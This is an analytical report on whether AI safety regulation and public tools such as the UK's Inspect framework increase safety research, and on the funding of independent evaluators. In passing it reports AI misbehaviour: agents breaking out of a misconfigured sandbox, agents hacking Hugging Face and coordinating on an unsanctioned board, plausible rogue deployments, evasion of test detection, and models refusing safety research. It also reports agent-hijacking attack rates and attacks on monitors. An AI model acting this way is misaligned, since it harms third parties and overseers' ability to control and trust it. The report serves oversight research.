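The kind of research companies gave up matters as much as the amount. At 12 oil refiners, in years when alternative energy made up a larger share of patents, refining tended to make up a smaller share (a correlation of −0.70), as did drilling from 1973 to 1987 (−0.65). Some negative correlation is automatic because shares must add up to 100 percent, but these correlations are strong. Popp concluded in *Where does energy R&D come from?*, a summary for the economics site VoxEU, that worries about displacement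 were minimal because the losses fell on fossil fuel research. *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports a similar pattern in another study: a 10 percent rise in fuel prices increased clean innovation by 10 percent and reduced dirty innovation by 6 percent.

Two European studies come closer to measuring the effect of a legal duty. After Austria set new standards for volatile organic compounds, the fumes from paints and solvents, Roediger-Schluga surveyed the affected firms. Most had cancelled or postponed other research projects to make room for environmental ones. *Policy-Induced Environmental Technology and Inventive Efforts* (Hottenrott and Rexhäuser, 2015) covers German firms that had introduced environmental technology because regulation required it. These firms spent less on their own research than similar firms, especially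 if they had trouble raising money.

The German firms were mostly adopting technology, so the study is a better guide to compliance work than to research. Buying equipment took money from the research budget, much as drafting a safety framework might take staff from research. But an earlier version of the paper (2013) found no fall in the number of research projects under way or in their results. Perhaps the firms ran the same projects with less money, or perhaps the damage had yet to appear, since the study covers only the short term. Firms that received subsidies for their environmental technology did not cut research. *Climate-Related Innovations, Crowding Out, and Their Impact on Competitiveness* (Hottenrott, Rexhäuser and Veugelers, 2014) therefore recommends combining regulation with subsidies.

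Kneller and Manderson (2010), in *Environmental compliance costs and innovation activity in UK manufacturing industries*, studied up to 25 industries from 2000 to 2006. An extra £100 spent on running pollution controls raised environmental research spending by £5 to £6, and an extra £100 spent on equipment that cleans up emissions at the end of the production process raised it by £10 to £12. Total research spending did not rise, so companies apparently cut other research by at least as much.

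That inference is weaker than it looks, because environmental research was only about 1 percent of all research in the average industry, so a rise of a few pounds could easily go undetected in the total. Kneller and Manderson's estimates of how much £100 in running costs reduced total research ranged from £19 to £118, depending on which other factors they controlled for. Total research probably didn't grow, but the size of any fall is very uncertain. Jaffe and Palmer had found growth in total research in the United States.

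| Study | What increased | Effect on the company's other research |
|---|---|---|
| Popp and Newell, alternative energy firms | Energy patents | About one fewer patent for each new one |
| Popp and Newell, car firms | Energy patents | None detected |
| Roediger-Schluga, Austria | Environmental research after new standards | Most firms cancelled or postponed projects |
| Hottenrott and Rexhäuser, Germany | Environmental technology that rules required | Lower spending; no fall in number of projects |
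| Kneller and Manderson, UK | Environmental research | Total research flat or lower |

### What the versions imply for AI duties

If the weak version holds for AI, legal duties will increase research on the risks they cover, but safety research as a whole may not grow. Suppose a developer has 60 staff-years of research on tests for dangerous capabilities and 140 on other safety problems, such as interpretability. A new law raises the first figure to 70, as the weak version predicts. If four of the ten extra staff-years come from the other safety projects and the rest from outside the safety team, total safety research rises to 206. If all ten come from the other projects, the total stays at 200. If paperwork also takes five staff-years from the safety team, it falls to 195.

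Displacement would do little harm if the extra researchers came from work on making models more capable, much as the oil refiners did less research on drilling. The environmental studies suggest that displacement happens inside companies, especially where money is tight. Frontier developers have plenty of money, but shortages of experienced safety researchers and computing power could cause similar displacement within a safety team. Popp cites evidence that a sudden increase in research funding partly goes into higher pay for existing scientists, and recommends growing budgets gradually so that new people have time to train.

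As a rough estimate of the weak effect, if AI compliance stimulated safety research at the same rate as in the British figures, 5 to 12 percent of its cost, then 40 staff-years of compliance would produce two to five extra staff-years of research. The true figure could well be negative, because AI compliance takes time from a company's scientists and running a water treatment plant does not.

Kneller and Manderson also found that the response depended on the size of the burden. In the five industries with the highest compliance costs, an extra £100 in running costs raised environmental research by about £8. In the five with the lowest costs, it reduced environmental research by about £6, perhaps because those firms met mild rules in the simplest direct way. This suggests that the American state laws, which add fairly little work, could reduce safety research, and that the European Code is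 more likely to increase it. But the estimates come from few industries.

The narrow version does not favour California's approach, under which each developer writes and follows its own safety framework. Porter and van der Linde wanted rules that are strict about the result and flexible about the method. A factory under an emissions tax can choose any technology but not how much pollution counts as acceptable, whereas a developer under California's law chooses both its methods and its risk thresholds. No pollution study described here tests a rule that lets companies choose both.

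| Type of duty | Pollution example | AI example | Reason to keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on the harm, any method | Emissions tax | None in force | Every reduction saves money |
| Required method or test | Prescribed scrubber | Fixed list of capability tests | Ends when the company passes |
| Company sets its own goal | Voluntary target | California and New York frameworks | Only the company's own ambition |
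| Publication | Public register of toxic releases | Transparency reports | Pressure from investors and the public |

Prescribed tests have the same weakness as the old scrubber rule. Once a developer has passed, it has no legal reason to invent a harder test, and a model may come to recognise the old ones. But prescribed tests guarantee a minimum of work, which a self-written framework does not, and they make it possible to compare companies. A company that has done very little testing would probably learn more from a required list than from drafting its own policy.

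Publication may influence companies more than it appears to. When the United States first published companies' toxic releases, the share prices of listed firms fell on average. Konar and Cohen found that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions most. Safety reports could put similar pressure on listed AI developers. But investors can compare tonnes of toxic releases across firms more easily than the arguments in safety reports, and a poorly run developer can write a reassuring report.

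The closest AI equivalent of a strict but flexible rule would require a company to show that it would detect a model evading its monitoring, with an evaluator able to reject its evidence. Each developer could choose its method, and better detection research would make the requirement easier to meet. The obstacle is that misalignment is harder to measure than pollution. Instruments can measure sulphur dioxide in a chimney, but METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment. A regulator can't tax or cap something that nobody can measure, so research on measurement has to come before the kind of rule Porter had in mind. A duty to fund that research would be a sensible first step.

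ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) lists 12 conditions that make innovation more likely. Frontier AI meets several of them, because the companies compete hard, have spare resources and can pursue many unexplored technical approaches. Other conditions are missing, at least in the United States. These include companies expecting compliance to be expensive, enforcement to be credible and rules to become stricter, and doubting that higher authorities will force the regulator to relax. The state laws have modest fines, and the White House has asked Congress to override the laws it considers cumbersome. A company that expects a law to be overridden has little reason to start a three-year research project to comply with it.

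Rules can also stimulate the wrong kind of research. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah distinguish compliance innovation, in which firms find new ways to meet a rule, from circumventive innovation, in which they find new ways to avoid it, and associate the latter with narrowly drawn rules. The AI laws determine coverage starting from a count of training operations, so a developer near the threshold could assign its best engineers to getting the same capabilities from fewer operations. That work would make models more capable while taking them outside the law's coverage.

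## Government-built evaluation tools used again in research

Before regulators can set a strict safety target, someone has to work out how to measure whether a model meets it, and that requires software. The British government has funded some of this software and released it for free. The best-known example is Inspect, a framework for testing AI models built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body set up in November 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Researchers at other organisations now run their own experiments on Inspect, which is fairly good evidence that official safety work can lead to more research. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of legal duties, because no law required anyone to build Inspect.

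### How an evaluation framework works

An evaluation framework gives a model tasks, scores the results and records what happened. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation illustrates this with a false-belief test, which psychologists use to check whether a person understands that others can be mistaken. The table shows the framework's parts and what each does in that test.

| Part | What it does | In the false-belief test |
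|---|---|---|
| Task set | Lists prompts with their correct answers | Short stories, each ending in a question |
| Model interface | Sends the same request to models from different companies | Any model the researcher names |
| Solver or agent scaffold | Turns a prompt into an answer | The model reasons step by step, answers, then criticises its answer |
| Scorer | Compares the answer with the correct one | A second model judges whether they agree |
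| Log | Stores the prompts, answers and scores | A record for every story |

In one story, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the correct answer is the pantry. If the question were about Noah, the answer would be the bucket.

The code for this test is fewer than 20 lines long. A researcher can delete one line and rerun the test to see whether the self-criticism step improves the answers, or change a name in a command to try another company's model. The log keeps the model's full answers, so a colleague can check whether the second model graded them fairly.

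Tests of agents need much more infrastructure. They need an agent scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to it over many steps. They also need a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the agent can run code without reaching real systems. A badly configured sandbox can be dangerous, and one misconfigured test let Anthropic's models break into other organisations' systems. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (June 2026), every team that attempts serious evaluation develops much of this infrastructure from scratch.

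In a hypothetical case where building the infrastructure takes 12 staff-months and each test takes one more, five teams that each run four tests would spend 80 staff-months in total. If one team builds the infrastructure and the others each spend a month learning to use it, the total falls to about 36 staff-months, plus maintenance. Small groups gain the most. A university group that wants to run two tests would need 14 staff-months on its own but three with the shared framework, which could decide whether it runs them at all.

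### Who built Inspect and who maintains it

The UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect in May 2024. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, the UK government promised that Inspect would make it easier for a wide range of groups to develop evaluations. J.J. Allaire, who led the work, had previously worked on RStudio and Quarto, open-source tools for data analysis and publishing. In *Case study*, Allaire (2024) explained that the institute wanted common infrastructure for researchers, governments and developers, and made the code open partly to win their trust. Inspect's licence lets anyone use and change the code for free. The institute now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded.

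A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests of model behaviour and of skills such as coding and reasoning. The institute launched it in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, which runs AI safety projects, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and paid Arcadia Impact to manage it from January 2025.

The sums were small. In a September 2025 funding request, Arcadia Impact valued its work to date at about £110,000 and expected £53,000 for the next three months. It had asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2, down from 1.5. Donors then gave $50,000 to cover the gap. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that the project deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars from a large funder.

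The collection cost £53,000 a quarter, or about £212,000 a year, which is 0.3 percent of the £66 million that the UK AI Security Institute now lists as its annual funding. The figure leaves out Inspect itself, which must cost considerably more. Even so, a public body can evidently create a widely used tool and still underfund its upkeep. According to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* page, another London nonprofit now maintains the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance.

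### Who uses it

Download counts exaggerate how many people use Inspect. The *inspect-ai* page on pepy.tech, which tracks downloads of Python software, shows about 115 million in total. Its figures imply roughly 24 million over one quarter, but only 3.7 million in the last 30 days. The number of researchers using Inspect is unlikely to have fallen by almost two-thirds in a month, so much of the traffic probably comes from automated systems that reinstall the software whenever they test code.

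The number of contributors is more informative, because each had to write something that the maintainers accepted. Inspect Evals had just over 50 contributors when the UK AI Security Institute launched it and more than 240 by June 2026, though some may only have corrected a typo.

The clearest evidence of use is that two leading independent evaluators switched from their own software to Inspect. Apollo Research had built a framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a three-month trial, after which Apollo's staff decided to build all new evaluations on Inspect. They expected Inspect to gain features "which would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure sandboxes. They had also found it painful to convert their tests for partners who used different software. The drawbacks they expected were weeks of work to move their existing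 tests and less control over the design.

METR made a similar change. It recommends Inspect for new projects on the page for its earlier tool, *Vivaria*, and has since released *Hawk*, which runs Inspect evaluations on large numbers of cloud computers. A METR engineer quoted in the Playbook announcement calls Inspect "absolutely central" to the organisation's evaluations, so METR's tests of frontier models in 2026 probably ran on software the British government funded.

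A member of the British institute's staff quoted in Arcadia Impact's funding request says that the institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals.

### Research built on Inspect

Running an existing test on a new model produces little new knowledge, so projects that use Inspect to develop new methods are better evidence of crowding in. Anthropic built one of them, Petri, and released it in October 2025. In Petri, an AI "auditor" talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating the surroundings, and another model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Petri runs on Inspect. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

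The British institute in turn built on Petri. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants inside an AI company. They found that the auditor in the standard version of Petri sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, which could reveal to a model that it was being tested. They therefore copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

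Sonnet 4.5 rated the new version less test-like than the standard one in 74 percent of comparisons. When the new version simulated ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell the result from real use only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate. The models could still tell the sabotage tests from real use, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested might have passed.

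The work is substantive research because other groups can use its finding that copying a product's real tools makes tests harder to recognise as tests. It also shows how institutions can build on a shared framework. The government paid for Inspect, a company built an alignment tool on it, and government researchers made that tool more realistic and published how they did it.

Other projects use Inspect to study the tests themselves. *BenchMarker* (2026) is a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, such as questions a model may have seen in training, shortcuts that let it guess the answer, and badly written items. Its developers chose Inspect partly so that other researchers could easily extend the toolkit.

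Tests in a shared collection can still be unreliable. In 2025, eight staff at the British and American institutes sent Arcadia Impact detailed feedback on Inspect Evals. The problems they reported included tests that crashed, unnoticed errors in how tools were set up, and models that cheated undetected. Users had to check the tests themselves, which duplicated some of the work the collection was meant to save.

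In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct a published claim for each of 124 tests in one version of Inspect Evals. Only 14 came with enough evidence to do this. Researchers could run most of the other tests on a new model, but some of the evidence behind the original results was missing, such as the models' answers or the grading model's decisions.

Researchers could reconstruct AgentDojo, a test of how often attackers can hijack an AI agent. By the published method, attacks succeeded about 21 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and about 27 percent against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Another method, which also considers whether the agent did its legitimate job, reversed the order, giving 32 percent for Gemini and 20 percent for GPT-4o-mini on the same attacks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 ranked first under both methods. A shared framework saves researchers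 from rewriting the code, but they still have to decide what the score should measure.

### What would have happened without Inspect

Researchers had already built equivalents of Inspect. Apollo had a working framework, and METR had released Vivaria as open-source software. When METR compared Vivaria with Inspect, it listed several features that Inspect lacked, including a way for people to rate an agent's possible next actions. Without Inspect, the larger organisations would probably have kept using their own tools or agreed on one of them.

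The gain from public spending is therefore smaller than the total amount of research that uses Inspect. Apollo gained some months of engineering time and easier sharing with partners. The gain was probably larger for students and small groups that couldn't have built a sandbox. Apollo also gave a reason why a government tool may spread where a rival's would not. Its staff had hesitated to depend on software they didn't control, but the Inspect team's skill and the prospect of several years of maintenance reassured them. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs out of a similar concern, so that outsiders would regard the tool's results as neutral.

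Another objection is that public bodies hire from the same small field. The institute has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofits. One of its research directors came from Google DeepMind, and its vice-chair used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. If these people would otherwise have done safety research elsewhere, the institute's headcount overstates its contribution to the field.

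The objection applies less to the people who built the tools. Allaire came from general open-source software, and most of the Inspect Evals engineers named in the 2025 funding request came from ordinary technology jobs. The exceptions were the new technical lead, who had worked at the institute, and an engineer who was also contracting for Anthropic. Building a framework depends more on software engineering than on alignment expertise, so a government can expand this work without taking many researchers from other safety projects. When the institute hires a researcher from a company, the field may still gain, because the institute publishes tools that the company might have kept to itself.

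Inspect also helps some kinds of safety research far more than others. It suits tests of what models can do and how they behave. The UK AI Security Institute has added tools for related work, including ControlArena, which is for experiments on overseeing a model that may be working against its developer. Inspect is much less useful to interpretability researchers, whose main difficulty is understanding what a model's internal computations mean. They can use it to check whether a change inside the model alters its behaviour, but not to work out which change to make.

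Making one kind of research faster may also draw people away from other kinds. Suppose Inspect cuts the time for an evaluation paper from eight months to four, while an interpretability paper still takes eight. More doctoral students would choose evaluation, including some who would otherwise have worked on interpretability. Total safety research would probably rise, but interpretability research could fall.

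### Public spending is different from a legal duty

The institute built Inspect without any power over AI companies. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) notes that the institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation for access to new models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that the institute regained access after 17 days. Anyone could still run Inspect during that time because its code was already public.

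Inspect therefore supports the claim that governments can increase safety research by paying for it. To support the claim that legal duties increase it, we would need different evidence, such as a tool that a company built to meet a legal duty and then released. Such tools are hard to find. The table lists the origins of some released tools and documents.

| Tool or document | Who made it | Why | Response to a duty on developers? |
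|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | To test frontier models and help others do so | No |
| Petri | Anthropic | A research fellowship project | Apparently not |
| Vivaria | METR | Its own evaluations | No |
| Dangerous-capability tasks | Google DeepMind | A research paper | Apparently not |
| Safety framework template | METR | To help developers follow the European Code | Yes |

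Among the tools, Petri comes closest to being a response to a legal duty. Anthropic had already signed the European Code, which had applied for two months when Petri came out, and the tool is useful for the assessments that the Code requires. But Anthropic traces Petri to its fellowship programme and says it wanted to develop open alignment tools for everyone. Google DeepMind's tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, test whether an agent can do things it might need to do to spread copies of itself, such as installing a model or operating a Bitcoin wallet. Outside contributors added the tasks to Inspect Evals. METR's template is the only clear response to a legal duty, and it helps people write a document rather than run an experiment.

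The absence of examples is weak evidence, because the laws are new and companies rarely explain which projects their lawyers requested. Examples are also likely to be few because publishing a test can spoil it, since later models may train on the questions, and a company that has paid for a better test has little reason to give it to rivals. A legal duty to release tools could overcome the reluctance to help rivals, but California's law doesn't contain one.

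The same law provides for a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers more access to computing power (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The cluster would preferably be within the University of California. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and its work depends on the legislature funding it. If the state builds the cluster, it could ease a shortage of computing power among researchers outside the companies, which free software can't do. Any resulting research would again be evidence for public spending, even though the law also regulates developers.

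Legal duties and public tools could still reinforce each other. The European Code calls for independent evaluators, who will need software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Inspect could become the industry standard and make it much cheaper to start an evaluation firm. Inspect would also reduce developers' compliance work. If a law requires 20 tests and Inspect cuts the work on each from two staff-weeks to one, the company saves 20 staff-weeks that it could use for research.

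Britain may soon combine the two approaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that the government had proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. The institute might then be able to rely on the law where it now relies on companies' goodwill. But companies might respond by sharing only what the law requires, leaving the institute's researchers with less to study than they have now.

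## Paid assessments as a source of income for independent evaluators

Free software has made it cheaper to test a frontier model, but the people who run the tests still have to be paid. The new rules could bring them a great deal of money, because Illinois's annual audits, the European Code and the White House accord all call for outside assessors. If the money goes to organisations that also do safety research, compliance work could expand research outside the developers even while it displaces some inside them.

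### Who assesses the models, and who pays

METR is funded mainly by donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even spread over five years, that would be about $14 million a year, so Scott Alexander's estimate of a $5 million annual budget is probably out of date. METR plans to spend the money on studying what AI agents can do on their own, tracking recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of their successors), testing companies' monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents. Research and assessment share one budget, so METR does not need to make a profit on assessments to pay for research.

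OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supported METR in kind, with access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for model use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. These grants can be large. In March 2026, attackers broke into an app that a METR researcher had put online and took a key that gave access to public models. Over three weeks, they used credits worth about $600,000, which a developer had granted for free. METR (2026) explained that staff missed the theft partly because they were used to heavy usage and partly because nobody was paying, so there was no natural limit on spending. Woollacott (2026) noted in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that an organisation paying for its own usage might not have been so lucky.

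The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with public money. Several other organisations assess frontier models. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Apollo Research in deceptive behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit, builds tools for understanding models. Goodfire, a venture-funded interpretability company, is taking part in OpenAI's embedded pilot, although OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Developers and evaluators rarely publish their contracts, so outsiders usually can't tell how much of an evaluator's income comes from the companies it assesses.

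| Assessor | Main source of money | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Access and free model usage |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Voluntary access |
| Accenture's Faculty | Anthropic and Accenture | Payment and access like an employee's |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The developer under audit | Payment and whatever the audit needs |

### What an assessment costs

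Evaluators can spend far more on model usage than on staff. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, examined how the agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. METR reportedly spent about $400,000 on model usage in six days on one incident, and reportedly put the cost of a two-month study at more than $10 million.

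If those figures are right, usage cost about $67,000 a day. Three people at half a million dollars a year each would cost roughly $30,000 over the same six days. The $400,000 is also more than Inspect Evals costs to maintain for a year. Two months at the same daily rate would come to $4 million, so the longer study must involve much heavier usage, more people or both. A university group could not afford this without free tokens, which a developer can stop supplying.

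Some useful assessments are much cheaper. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. That is six staff-weeks, or about $58,000 at the same pay, excluding any usage costs.

An evaluator also has to protect what developers show it. In May 2026 attackers, possibly looking for access to frontier models, probed METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to phish its staff. METR has since hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer, bought more help from outside consultants and separated its public applications from its internal systems. These costs hardly depend on how many models an evaluator tests. An organisation of 50 people can afford a security team of two or three, but the same team would take up a large part of a five-person research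 group's budget.

### Accenture's billion and METR's six

Anthropic announced the largest private plan so far on 18 September 2026. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff, whereas ordinary outside testers often see only the finished model. Accenture's staff will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test safeguards.

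Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Accenture agreed in January to buy Faculty, then a British start-up with about 400 employees that had worked closely with the UK government, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's half averages at least $200 million a year, which is large for a field in which METR's $71 million was remarkable. However, $200 million would cover only a little over three days of Anthropic's computing at its spending rate in the second quarter of 2026. The investments are expectations rather than contractual commitments, and "capacity" could include training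 consultants or writing software as well as studying models.

Accenture is also a large customer and business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. It said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet.

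METR's arrangement began a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face, among others.

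The new terms give METR more freedom than it had when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's misalignment claims, when the company could have blocked publication. Anthropic now has no veto over METR's risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, though it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

### How much of the money could pay for research

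An assessment fee can support research in two ways. Some of the assessment may be research, such as inventing a new way to test a monitor. The evaluator may also charge more than the work costs and spend the difference on questions that no client has asked. Suppose a six-person team costs $3 million a year and the developer pays $3.6 million, 20 percent above cost. The extra $600,000 would pay for about one more researcher.

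The table shows the share of a fee that supports research under different assumptions. An assessment with a 30 percent share contains a fair amount of new experimental work, while one with a 5 percent share is close to an Illinois audit.

| Who receives the fee | Assessment is 30% research | Assessment is 5% research |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit that spends its 20% markup on research | 42% | 21% |
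| Evaluator that charges only its costs | 30% | 5% |
| Company that keeps its 20% markup as profit | 25% | 4% |

If all of Anthropic's $200 million a year went to Accenture as fees on the terms in the bottom row, between $8 million and $50 million would support research. Even the lower figure exceeds Alexander's old estimate for the whole of METR. The range is wide because the amount depends almost entirely on what the client orders.

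The money adds to research only if it employs people who would otherwise be doing work other than research. At $500,000 a person, $200 million would employ 400 people, as many as Faculty had when Accenture bought it. If a tenth of them came from safety research, 40 research posts elsewhere would be left empty. The field would lose 40 staff-years of research and gain 20 if research made up 5 percent of the new work, or 120 if it made up 30 percent. The field has a net gain whenever the research share of the new work exceeds the share of staff hired away from research.

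Faculty's existing staff came from an applied AI business and could enlarge the pool of evaluators, but few of them are likely to have the experience needed to judge whether a model is deceiving its testers. METR's recent growth shows that money can attract staff. METR credited donors with helping it hire researchers, some from leading doctoral programmes, and make its best infrastructure contractors permanent. Some of the new researchers would probably have worked on AI safety anyway.

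### What the November assessment gave other researchers

METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research was an unusually favourable case. Donors paid METR's staff, and Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, a judgement outsiders could not have made with any confidence. Regulators and other developers can use that finding even if they never see the data behind it.

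Other researchers can't do much to improve on METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended significantly on it, so readers can tell where the argument has gaps but can't fill them. Another group that wanted to measure the same thing at Google or OpenAI would have METR's conclusion and reasoning, but not the numbers it would need to check whether METR's approach worked.

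METR's own researchers may not be able to use all of the evidence either, because METR restricts internal access to sensitive company information. Developers would not trust it otherwise. The people who work on an assessment learn how to read a company's internal data and what to ask for next time. That experience is valuable, but it spreads more slowly than a published dataset, and METR loses it when those people leave.

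Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing exactly how a company speeds up AI research could add to the acceleration the assessment was meant to monitor. That reason would not apply to most findings about weak monitors or misbehaving agents, because rivals could use them to make their own systems safer. Paid assessments of those subjects should therefore give other researchers more published findings to use.

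In September, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on opaque judgement to develop safety standards. Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote in a personal capacity that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test means only that training taught the model to pass it.

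### Evaluators who become auditors

Cotra's argument implies that the scarce people who could develop those methods should spend most of their time doing so. METR used to say something similar. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that its top priority was developing the science of evaluations and that it did not need to be an auditor to succeed. METR also asked people not to call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude audits. It now has six people inside one developer and will probably get requests from others.

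Steady demand for assessments could turn an independent evaluator into a consultancy. Clients want a report by a certain date and will usually pay for an existing test rather than the development of a new one. The evaluator hires more people to run that test, then has to manage them and relies on the next contract to pay their salaries. Research can become a smaller part of the work without anyone deciding to give it up.

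METR's Frontier Risk Report shows that assessment can also advance research. METR studied internal models at four companies, using four of its own benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. This finding is about a class of AI systems, and METR built some of the tools needed to reach it. Because donors paid for the project and METR chose the question, it is better evidence that philanthropy can advance research than that fees can.

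Large firms could also displace small research groups. A developer's purchasing department will find it easier to sign one contract with a firm that already has security certificates, insurance and hundreds of staff than ten contracts with specialists. Small groups might survive as subcontractors, as SecureBio could for biology, but the large firm would choose the questions. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Specialists have an advantage in expertise, but a large firm may well be better at repeating a test in the same way for years.

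### Dependence on the client

An evaluator that needs a developer's money has a reason to keep the developer happy. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic even without fees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

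The point about authority is the most convincing, and it applies to any evaluator that a developer has let in voluntarily. What METR has published counts against the point about closeness, including its judgement that Anthropic's case on misalignment was "far from adequate". But an evaluator that got most of its income from Anthropic would risk losing more money than METR did by publishing that judgement.

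Accenture looks less dependent on a single client than a small nonprofit would be. If Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3 percent of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. A nonprofit with $14 million in donations that accepted the $3.6 million contract would get a fifth of its income from one client. Accenture's risk lies more in its other business with Anthropic, since a harsh report could annoy a partner whose product it has trained 30,000 people to use. Its subsidiary Faculty might also come to depend on the contract, even though Accenture as a whole doesn't.

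American financial auditors have faced the same conflict of interest, since they are paid by the companies they audit. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays.

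Illinois's AI law has the same basic structure, since the developer hires and pays the auditor. A developer that dislikes one year's audit can look for a more agreeable auditor the next year, if enough qualified firms exist. The law limits this choice by requiring auditors to have expertise in model safety, but that requirement also favours the people whom research most needs to keep.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for independent evaluators, proposed stricter rules in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories published on the same day as the Accenture announcement. Under its financial conditions, embedded evaluators should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. They should also have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Accenture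 would not qualify to evaluate Anthropic under these conditions, since its other business with the company is plainly significant.

Under Anthropic's criteria, which overlap with the Forum's, an evaluator should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass that test because of its size and still fail the Forum's ban on other commercial ties. Several signatories run organisations that might compete with Accenture for such contracts, including Transluce, FAR.AI and Meridian Labs, so the ban would suit them. It is still sensible, for the same reason that Sarbanes-Oxley adopted something like it.

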